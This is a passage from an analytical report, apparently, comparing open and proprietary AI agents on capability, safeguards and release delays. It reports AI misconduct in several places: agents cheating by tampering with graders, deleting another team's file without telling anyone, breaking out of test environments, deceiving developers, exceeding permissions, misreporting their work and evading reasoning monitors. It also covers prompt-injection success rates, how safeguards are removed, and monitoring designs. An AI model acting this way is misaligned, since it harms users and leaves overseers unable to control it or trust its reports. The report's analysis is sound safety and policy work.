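Hugging Face figures reported by 凤凰网 fit this prediction. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test that runs every model in the same harness, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both solved 69% of the problems, against 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the top model. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task, and Claude Fable 5 cost $13.41. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the open models scored below 10%. An open agent might therefore be a good substitute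 for a proprietary one in software engineering but a very poor one in scientific work.

### What the estimates miss

Most of these tests consist of tasks that a program can mark, and developers can train for exactly that kind of task. Much office work is harder to mark. On GDPval-AA, in which experts grade professional work such as reports, Mozilla found that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means it should win about 63% of direct comparisons. This was the largest Elo difference among the tests on which Mozilla could compare the two.

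Long documents are another weakness. Mozilla reports a test in which models had to find several facts hidden in a million-token text. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%. An always-on agent has to keep track of months of messages and files, so this difference could matter more to its user than a few points on a coding test.

Lambert also suspects that Chinese developers approach benchmarks in a way that makes their models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are, because good scores attract attention. Distillation can have the same effect. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse on everything else.

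Small differences in per-step accuracy compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes a 50-step task in 61% of attempts. At 97% per step, it finishes in 22%. Real agents recover from some mistakes, but the calculation helps explain why open models that nearly matched proprietary ones on OSWorld's short tasks fell well behind on its longer ones.

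Finally, every estimate starts from the day a proprietary model became public. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, as Raschka points out, so open developers may be further behind the best models than behind the best public ones. For copying a product, the public date is the right one, since nobody can buy an agent that runs on an unreleased model.

### Hosting, integrations and users

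A developer with a good harness and an open-weight model still has to turn them into something people can rely on. Mozilla's survey suggests that many don't manage it. In the survey, 79% of developers use open models, 71% use closed ones, and half use both. But open models reach production, meaning regular use in a working product or business, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

Developers surveyed by Mozilla were less likely to say that open models performed poorly (17%) than to name the cost of computing (27%), security and legal compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) or the difficulty of deployment (23%) as a problem. Those who had given up on open models complained more about operational problems than those who still used them, but the two groups complained about cost and compliance at similar rates. Larger companies were better at getting closed models into production but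 no better with open ones, and Mozilla concludes that the obstacle is a lack of tools rather than money.

Closed providers usually supply security certification and privacy guarantees that a business would otherwise have to arrange itself. The survey covers models in general. Agents are probably harder to deploy than models alone, because each one also needs a secure computer to work on and access to the customer's accounts.

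A copier doesn't have to buy chips, however. Even a small project can easily rent hosting from specialist companies that run open-weight models and charge for each use. One of them, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers had handled in late March. Eight of the ten most used models that month on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, had open weights.

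Connections to other services take longer to copy, and Dots have thousands of them. An AI coding tool can quickly write a connector to one app, but somebody has to repair it whenever the app changes, and volunteers may not keep making those repairs year after year. Some connections, such as Muse's purchase protection through Stripe, also depend on a contract.

Users are the hardest part to copy, as Muse showed when it overtook OpenClaw within weeks.

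## Do open copies keep the original's safeguards?

A copy keeps a safeguard only if it includes the part of the product that contains it. A developer who rebuilds the harness but pays to use the original's model keeps any safeguards trained into that model and only some of the checks on the company's servers, but loses the checks in the company's harness. If the developer switches to an open-weight model, the copy also loses the original's trained safeguards and has only those trained into the new model, if any.

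### Operator's safeguards

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards on Operator, the company's browser agent, in unusual detail. OpenAI first ran the model without them on 100 requests of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 mistakes. Users could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially serious: the model emailed the wrong person, twice removed labels from many emails at once, put the wrong date on a reminder to take medicine, and ordered the wrong food.

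Operator's main safeguard was a requirement to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. In a test of 607 tasks covering 20 kinds of risky action, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. It also declined some tasks, such as bank transactions and share trading.

The software around an agent's model often handles purchase confirmations, but OpenAI trained Operator's model to ask the user before buying. When OpenAI later moved Operator to a version of o3, it gave that model extra training on when to confirm and when to refuse. Because the model learned these behaviors in training, developers who pay to use it get them too.

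Other safeguards were part of OpenAI's product and did not carry over to open copies. Operator's "watch mode" paused the agent on sensitive sites such as email whenever the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI also blocked Operator from many gambling sites and gun retailers, ran a second model to detect possible prompt injection and pause the agent, and reviewed how people used the service.

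| Safeguard | Where it sat | Harness copy using OpenAI's model | Fully open copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful tasks | Model | Kept, though easier to get around | Depends on the new model |
| Confirming purchases and emails | Model | Kept, unless instructions override it | Depends on the new model |
| Watch mode | Harness | Lost unless rebuilt | Lost unless rebuilt |
| Blocked websites | OpenAI's hosted browser | Lost unless rebuilt | Lost unless rebuilt |
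| Prompt injection monitor | Hosted service | Partly kept | Lost unless rebuilt |
| Review of use for abuse | Hosted service | Partly kept | Lost |

Developers who copy Operator can reproduce some of its protection against prompt injection by writing better instructions, but much of that protection came from other measures. OpenAI tested the agent on 31 scenarios in which prompt injection had worked on earlier versions. The attacks succeeded in 62% of them without any protection, 47% with added instructions, and 23% with the final model.

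These safeguards also made Operator less useful. It refused 45% of requests meant to reveal needless refusals, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. Some users with no harmful intent would therefore have had a reason to prefer a less cautious copy.

### How easily a developer or user can remove a check

OpenAI began selling Operator's model to selected developers on 11 March 2025. The company kept the checks for prompt injection and sensitive sites, monitored for abuse, and supplied a container for running the agent. But it warned that developers could rewrite the system message, the standing instructions given to the model first, and that this made it easier to get the model to break its rules. Developers could also let the agent work outside a browser, where a successful injection might do more damage. When Operator moved to o3, the developer version stayed on the older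 model, so copies of the harness that used it did not get the additional safety training.

A single sentence in the prompt may be enough to stop a model from asking for confirmation. OpenAI included such a sentence in its sample OSWorld prompt, explaining that nobody would be watching. OpenAI didn't report how often the model asked anyway, but it presumably expected the instruction to work. A developer could put the same sentence in a harness's standing instructions, and its users might never see it.

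People use OpenClaw, an open agent, for many of the tasks Operator handled, though it wasn't a copy of Operator. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* compares it with ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor. Unlike ChatGPT agent, OpenClaw has no mandatory approval step. Once the user has set a goal and granted permissions, it can carry out each action without asking, including payments if the user has allowed them. An OpenClaw user who wants the check on purchases that ChatGPT agent provides by default has to set it up.

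### OpenClaw's security record in early 2026

OpenClaw became famous in late January 2026, and security problems followed almost immediately. Trend Micro reports that badly configured installations and unvetted skills exposed millions of records. These included email addresses, private messages, login details for other services, and API tokens, which give a program access to an account.

Attackers also published harmful skills in OpenClaw's public hub. Members of the criminal forum Exploit.in discussed using skills to help run botnets (networks of hijacked computers). A survey that Trend Micro cites found that one in five organisations had OpenClaw running without the IT department's approval. Trend Micro sells software for finding such installations, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Its figure of millions also counts exposed records, and criminals may have taken far fewer.

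*Your Agent, Their Asset* (April 2026) describes 12 attack scenarios that researchers from several universities and companies tested on a live OpenClaw installation. The attacks targeted the skills, identity and stored knowledge that the agent keeps between sessions. Success rates were high with all four proprietary models tested (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4). The researchers concluded that the weakness lay in the agent's design. An OpenClaw agent can therefore be unsafe even when it runs on one of the best-protected models.

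For other attacks, the choice of model matters a great deal. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) reports a March test of malicious commands in which OpenClaw ran on six models with no added protection. OpenClaw blocked 17% of the attacks with DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, and 83% with the best of the six. The harness was the same each time, so the 66-point difference came from the models. An OpenClaw user can change models by editing one setting, which could raise or lower the share of attacks blocked by roughly that much.

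The two results are compatible, because a well-trained model may recognise a dangerous command but still trust a file that appears to be part of its own memory.

### Prompt injection in open and closed models

The widest comparison so far is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and includes open-weight models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open models did much worse than closed ones on prompt injection.

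PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tested many of the same models on realistic office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, with an attack hidden in the material. PromptArmor sells security services, and its test measures something different from Gray Swan's, but in both tests Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon were far more resistant than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The table shows the percentage chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeded in Gray Swan's test, and the percentage of PromptArmor's test cases in which the attack succeeded. Lower percentages are better.

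| Model | Weights | Gray Swan | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | closed | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | closed | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | – | 7.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | – | 10.0 |
| Kimi K3 | open | – | 31.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | – | 33.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | – | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 64.7 | 50.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | open | 94.3 | – |
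| Grok 4.5 | closed | – | 91.4 |

Gray Swan's figures are cumulative, so Nemotron's 94.3% doesn't mean that 94.3% of the attacks worked. If each attack has the same chance p of success, and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^15

On that assumption, a single attack would succeed about 17% of the time against Nemotron, 7% against Kimi K3.1 Pro and 0.2% against Gemini 4 Argon. An always-on agent reads new emails and web pages all day, so even a small chance per attack can add up.

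The gap in resistance to attack between the best closed models and the open ones seems to be recent. PromptArmor found no clear difference between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released by August 2026, given margins of error of almost seven points either way. OpenAI then reduced the attack success rate to 7.6% with GPT-6 Astra, while Moonshot AI's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did worse than Kimi K3 despite being more capable. An open copy that performs as well as the original may therefore be much easier to hijack.

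Being closed doesn't make a model safe either. PromptArmor's attacks on xAI's Grok 4.5 succeeded in 91.4% of cases, a higher rate than for any open model it tested. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public prompt injection contest with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British governments' AI testing bodies. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once.

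These comparisons mostly test models, but a copy's user runs a model inside a particular harness. The Trajectory Labs test of Codex showed that a safeguard in the harness can stop many attacks that would succeed against the model alone. Depending on its quality, the harness could therefore make up for part of an open model's weakness or undermine a closed model's strength.

### Cheating and harmful requests

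An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. Gray Swan measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that marks their work. The test had 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

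The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. The closed models ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, nearly as often as the open model that cheated least. The results are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Switching to an open model would probably increase cheating for users of OpenAI's newest models but would reduce it for users of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

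Closed models also differ widely in how well they refuse harmful requests. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research group FAR.AI estimated the cost to an attacker of getting a model's reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. In Gray Swan's November contest, participants got past the safeguards of 24 models at rates from 0.3% of attempts for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for the open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

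These refusals protect less in an open-weight model than you would expect from the test scores, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further to stop refusing. The provider of a closed model can also notice repeated attempts to get around refusals and close the account, which isn't possible when someone runs an open model on their own computer.

### The case for open agents

Supporters of open agents can reply that many of these comparisons exist only because OpenClaw is open. Researchers could install it, attack it and publish the results without asking anyone. By April 2026, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) had presented 205 test cases in 13 categories for six agents of this type. Operator's figures come from OpenAI's own tests. Outsiders could try to trick Operator, but they couldn't read its code or check how OpenAI had arrived at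 92%.

Outsiders can also repair an open agent. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* adds the approval step that OpenClaw lacked. The step compares each proposed action with 35 patterns of risky behaviour, and can block the action, record it or require a person's approval. Nvidia's NemoClaw and the smaller NanoClaw serve the same purpose. A customer who thinks a proprietary agent asks for approval too rarely has to wait for the company to change it.

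Running an agent on the user's own machine also has advantages. OpenClaw keeps its memory there, so a break-in at one company can't expose every user's stored history at once. No company can loosen the agent's permissions through an update the user doesn't want.

Trend Micro's comparison supports part of this case. It found that OpenClaw and ChatGPT agent were similar in most of the capabilities it examined, and therefore shared many of the same risks. Both were vulnerable to prompt injection, and both could leak information about the user or spread a problem from one connected account to another. OpenClaw's persistent memory, contact with other agents and lack of enforced approval increased those risks, but Trend Micro found no new kinds of risk. It concluded that even a perfectly configured installation would be risky, because giving any agent broad permissions is dangerous.

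The argument for openness is weaker for people who never change the settings. A published fix protects only those who install it, and publishing the flaw helps attackers find the people who haven't. OpenAI could update Operator's injection monitor centrally, and after testers discovered new attacks, it raised the share of attacks the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in one day. OpenClaw's developers can publish an update as quickly, but each user has to install it and also turn on the sandbox. Openness therefore helps most in organisations with security staff, who can inspect OpenClaw, restrict it and possibly make it safer than a product whose settings they can't change. Trend Micro advises other people against using it casually.

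### Are copies more harmful per user?

Nobody seems to have measured this. A fair comparison would need the number of harmful incidents per user, or preferably per task, for an open agent and a proprietary one doing similar work. OpenClaw has about 3.2 million users, but dividing the millions of exposed records by that number wouldn't give an incident rate, because one faulty installation can leak thousands of records. Muse and Dots have no comparable incident count. OpenClaw's early users were also more technical than most people and often gave it more access, so a higher accident rate among them might partly reflect how they used it.

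Operator's test results give a rough idea of how much a missing confirmation might matter. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. This is so close to the 92% of cases in which Operator asked that it probably assumes users catch every mistake they are shown. If they catch only a fraction f, the share of the risk that remains is

1 − 0.92 × f

If users are perfectly attentive, the original's approval requests leave 8% of the risk, and a copy that never asks for approval is about 12 times as risky. But Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve. At that rate, 87% of the risk remains, and the copy is about 1.1 times as risky as the original. People probably check a shopping total more carefully than a line of code, so the true figure for purchases is likely somewhere between the two.

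In the autumn of 2026, the difference was larger and better documented for attacks by outsiders. In PromptArmor's test, an attack on an agent running Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five times as likely to succeed as one on an agent running Claude Fable 5.2, and about 20 times as likely as one on an agent running Gemini 4 Carbon. A fully open copy with default settings is therefore probably more dangerous to its user than the most careful companies' agents are on the same task. A harness copy that runs on one of those companies' models, in a sandbox and with an approval step, may be about as safe as the original.

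## How long have developers managed to hold autonomous features back?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several paragraphs, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August while outside researchers studied misuse and ways to recognise GPT-2's writing.

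Two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of the full-sized model in August and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. OpenAI released its own version on 5 November, almost nine months after announcing the model. It acknowledged that others had published larger models since August, but said it was following its original plan and had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

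GPT-2 could only write. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have also delayed or restricted systems that act, and those delays have mostly been shorter.

### Operator

The technology news site The Information reported in January 2025 that OpenAI had not yet released a computer-operating agent partly because it feared prompt injection. Anthropic had already released a test version of Claude's computer use to developers in October 2024, with a warning that instructions on a web page could override the user's.

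OpenAI launched Operator later that month, three months after Anthropic's release. It is unclear how much of that gap was due to caution, because OpenAI had not announced a delay. OpenAI made Operator more resistant to prompt injection before the launch, but it would have had to do some of that work anyway.

Open copies played no visible part in OpenAI's launch of Operator. Agent S2, the open harness that caught up with Operator on the OSWorld test, appeared seven weeks later. Anthropic was the competitor already ahead of OpenAI at the launch.

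### Anthropic's browser pilot

Anthropic was more cautious with its next agent of this kind. On 26 August 2025 it gave 1,000 subscribers on its most expensive plan Claude for Chrome, an extension that reads pages, clicks and fills in forms in the user's own browser. It said it wanted to learn about prompt injection from real use before offering the extension more widely.

Anthropic also published results from 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. Without new protections, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking the user. The new protections reduced the overall success rate to 11.2%, and reduced the rate for four browser-specific attacks from 35.7% to zero.

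A rate of 11.2% is still high for an agent that reads web pages all day. If each attack independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts. This supports Anthropic's decision to start with 1,000 people.

Anthropic opened the extension to the rest of that plan's subscribers in November and to all paying customers in December, just under four months after the pilot began. By then it reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against its newest model, Claude Opus 4.5. The two rates come from different tests, so they don't measure the improvement exactly, but the later test was probably harder because its attacker adapted its attempts.

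By running a pilot, Anthropic limited how many people it exposed to the risk, but the public could already use such agents from other developers. OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent about six weeks before the pilot, and anyone could install the open-source Browser Use.

### The restricted Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in widely used software. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable.

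Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos to other customers two months later, in June, and that Dianne Penn, who manages research products there, called the release "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic still offers separate versions. According to its November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

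Anthropic has restricted one set of abilities for more than seven months while selling most of what the model can do. This costs much less than withholding the whole model, which may be why this restriction has lasted longer than the other recent ones.

OpenAI had a model with similar abilities by September 2026, and it restricted that model too. Anthropic did not drop its own restriction in response to the rival model. Semafor compared the two releases.

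### The four-week delay of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an agent running on its models had attacked Hugging Face, the company that had copied Deep Research in 24 hours. OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and the agents broke into real systems outside the test. GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was not involved. But on 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks.

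A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached that threshold, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risk. Anthropic had already limited which customers could use Mythos for much the same reason, so the claim can only apply to slowing a model's development.

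OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer and restarted on 28 August.

OpenAI used the time partly to separate its experiments from the internet and from each other, so that an agent that broke out of one environment would not reach another. It also extended its monitoring with a detector that examines the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more capable systems, which check the agent's reasoning and actions. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring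 takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the results of changes to the model itself. In a test of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

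OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after it announced the slowdown. Selected organisations got it first, and OpenAI promised in *GPT-6 Astra* that paying ChatGPT users would get access over the following days. Only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

The new monitoring also became part of the product. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* explains that it covers all outside use of the model with tools and uses significant computing power. If the monitor stops an action in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a chance to review it and continue. If it stops an action when a developer's own program is calling the model, the task ends. The developer of a copied harness that runs on Astra therefore cannot remove this safeguard by changing the harness.

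The delay did not make Astra safe in every setting. On 28 September the British government's AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, posted comments from fake accounts and added malicious code to open-source projects. It often appeared to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI's test had found no such behaviour, probably because it offered the model a different temptation.

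### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. This is the clearest recent case of a company withholding a more autonomous agent.

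Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a statement to CTV News, quoted in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026). Jain said GPT-6.1 was less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning it was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. But "it didn't quite meet the bar" on keeping to what the user had authorised, or on telling the user accurately what it had done. OpenAI added that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend.

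Jain described a trade-off between these qualities. Suppose a user asks an agent to collect last year's invoices, and one folder is locked. A lazy agent stops there, even if the same invoices are in the user's email. A more persistent one looks in the email, which is useful if the user has allowed it. But it might also find a colleague's password and use it to open the folder. If it then reports only that it has collected all the invoices, the user can't tell that anything went wrong. Training that rewards finished tasks can encourage both the useful persistence and the unauthorized access.

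Gangwar's headline says the model "lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission", which is much stronger than Jain's wording. OpenAI's brief statement gives no failure rates, so readers can't tell how far below the standard GPT-6.1 fell. GPT-6 Astra's delay is much better documented.

The August post on pacing was published six weeks before this decision and does not mention GPT-6.1. In it, OpenAI commits to requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and to going beyond the existing Preparedness Framework. Jain's statement also refers to a standard for alignment, not to one of the framework's risk thresholds. OpenAI appears to have cancelled GPT-6.1 at its own discretion, not because a published rule required it to.

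Cancelling Astra 6.1 had a commercial cost. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the decision became public the day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected some people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

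At that event, OpenAI launched Dots on the older model, which it confirmed the same day in an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026). So although OpenAI had withheld a model, customers could immediately get an agent that worked for hours without supervision. That agent used the model whose simulated attacks the British institute had reported a day earlier.

The cancellation didn't stop the rest of the 6.1 series either. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, describes GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). GPT-6.1 had not been due until October, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for a new Astra model than OpenAI had planned. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of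 multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

Jackson reports that OpenAI intended to reuse the base model of GPT-6.1, meaning the model before it was trained how to behave, for future versions. GPT-6.2 may therefore be a retrained GPT-6.1, though OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed this.

The retraining, if that is what happened, fixed one of the two faults better than the other. According to the summary of the new model's system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents' work. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting its work, which resembles the misreporting that had counted against GPT-6.1. It was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of knowing when it was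 being tested.

Those signs make good test results harder to trust, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Gray Swan's independent results are more encouraging, as GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than any other model in that comparison. OpenAI seems to have used the seven weeks to produce a model that oversteps less, but released it with a known weakness in honest reporting.

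OpenAI never published GPT-6.1's scores, so no one can say when a competitor matched it. Anthropic was already selling Claude Fable 5.1 when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't catch up with Fable 5.1 until November. Customers who left OpenAI for a more capable agent that autumn had better proprietary options than open ones.

### What the frameworks allow if a rival goes first

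OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written into their safety policies that their own precautions may depend on what competitors do.

When OpenAI published the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

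Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would stop training a more dangerous model if its safeguards were not ready. In version 3.0, from February 2026, it dropped that promise and separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic still expects to delay development if it believes that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

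The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the least specific. It argues that some precautions do little for society unless every relevant company takes them, and warns that its own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Unlike OpenAI's framework, it doesn't require a public announcement before the company relies on this clause.

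These clauses give a company little reason to relax its safeguards because of a copy like OpenClaw. OpenAI's clause refers to other developers of frontier models and applies to severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A volunteer who builds a harness that doesn't ask users to confirm purchases is not such a developer, and OpenAI's framework doesn't require that confirmation. OpenAI could invoke the clause if a Chinese company published the weights of a model with Astra's hacking abilities and OpenAI could show that the model lacked comparable safeguards.

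OpenAI does not appear to have lowered a safeguard on GPT-6 Astra in response to a competitor's model, open or closed. Neither its August post on pacing nor its September post on the release gives such a model as a reason for doing so.

### Did rivals or open copies shorten the delays?

Rivals are the more visible source of pressure. In three of the recent cases, a competitor already sold something comparable. Anthropic did before OpenAI released Operator, OpenAI did before Anthropic released Claude for Chrome, and Anthropic did again when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. Jackson expects Anthropic to be tempted to exploit OpenAI's delays, and thinks companies further behind, such as Google and Meta, have even stronger incentives to do so.

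Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the August pause. She argued that pacing means giving a company "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety, not delaying for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautions that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will keep taking that time, and that whether they do will depend partly on market pressure.

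A lawsuit that became public in September alleges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX illegally agreed to slow AI development. If the plaintiffs are right, the delays of 2026 were coordinated, which makes them weaker evidence of how long one company can hold features back on its own.

No developer in these cases said that open copies were its reason for releasing what it had held back. A copy of the full GPT-2 model was already public when OpenAI released its own, but OpenAI said it was keeping to its plan. The closest example involves an open-weight model, not a copy of an agent. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman called it an impressive new competitor and announced that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", but he did not say that OpenAI had been holding any of them back for safety.

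Companies may not admit every motive, so their silence doesn't prove that copies had no effect. But their actions also suggest that copies didn't speed up releases. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation, making its models harder to copy. A company that saw copying as a threat to its business would respond this way, and doing so doesn't require releasing anything sooner.

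The table lists the delays in order. For the rival or open equivalent, it gives the earliest clear example and not necessarily the first.

| Held back | Main reason | Rival or open equivalent | Release | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news and spam | Open copy after 6 months | Full model after almost 9 months | Research on misuse and detection |
| Operator | Prompt injection, according to press reports | Anthropic's agent, 3 months before Operator | January 2025, after a delay of unknown length | Training and monitoring against injection |
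| Claude for Chrome | Prompt injection | ChatGPT agent, 6 weeks before the pilot | All paying customers after almost 4 months | A pilot with 1,000 users and better protections |
| Claude Mythos | Hacking ability | GPT-6 Astra after 5 months | Safer version after 2 months, full version still restricted | Repairs to important software |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hacking ability and unauthorised actions | Claude Mythos, 5 months earlier | After 4 weeks | Isolation, monitoring and further training |
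| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeding its permissions and misreporting its work | Unknown, since OpenAI published no scores | Never, but GPT-6.2 followed after 7 weeks | Probably retraining |

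## Does holding back achieve anything if others can copy?

Suppose a company has built an agent that can shop without asking its user to approve each payment, and decides to wait a year before selling it. Critics of such restraint argue that it prevents no harm, because another developer will offer the feature anyway, perhaps within days, and the people who want it will go there. They add that the company loses customers and some of its influence over how others build agents, and that waiting may even increase the harm if those customers move to a copy with worse safeguards.

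Anthropic has made this argument about its own models. After the company dropped its promise to pause training, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a lone pause could leave the world less safe, partly because the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators.

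Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and wants a pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious.

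People who doubt that one company can achieve much by holding back alone may still want everyone to slow down. In September 2026 several AI chief executives called for a slowdown, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted one too.

All these statements concern leading models and severe risks, not payment approvals. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The argument should be stronger for an ordinary product feature, because developers can rebuild a harness in days but need months to match a model.

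### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what has to be true for the argument to succeed. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

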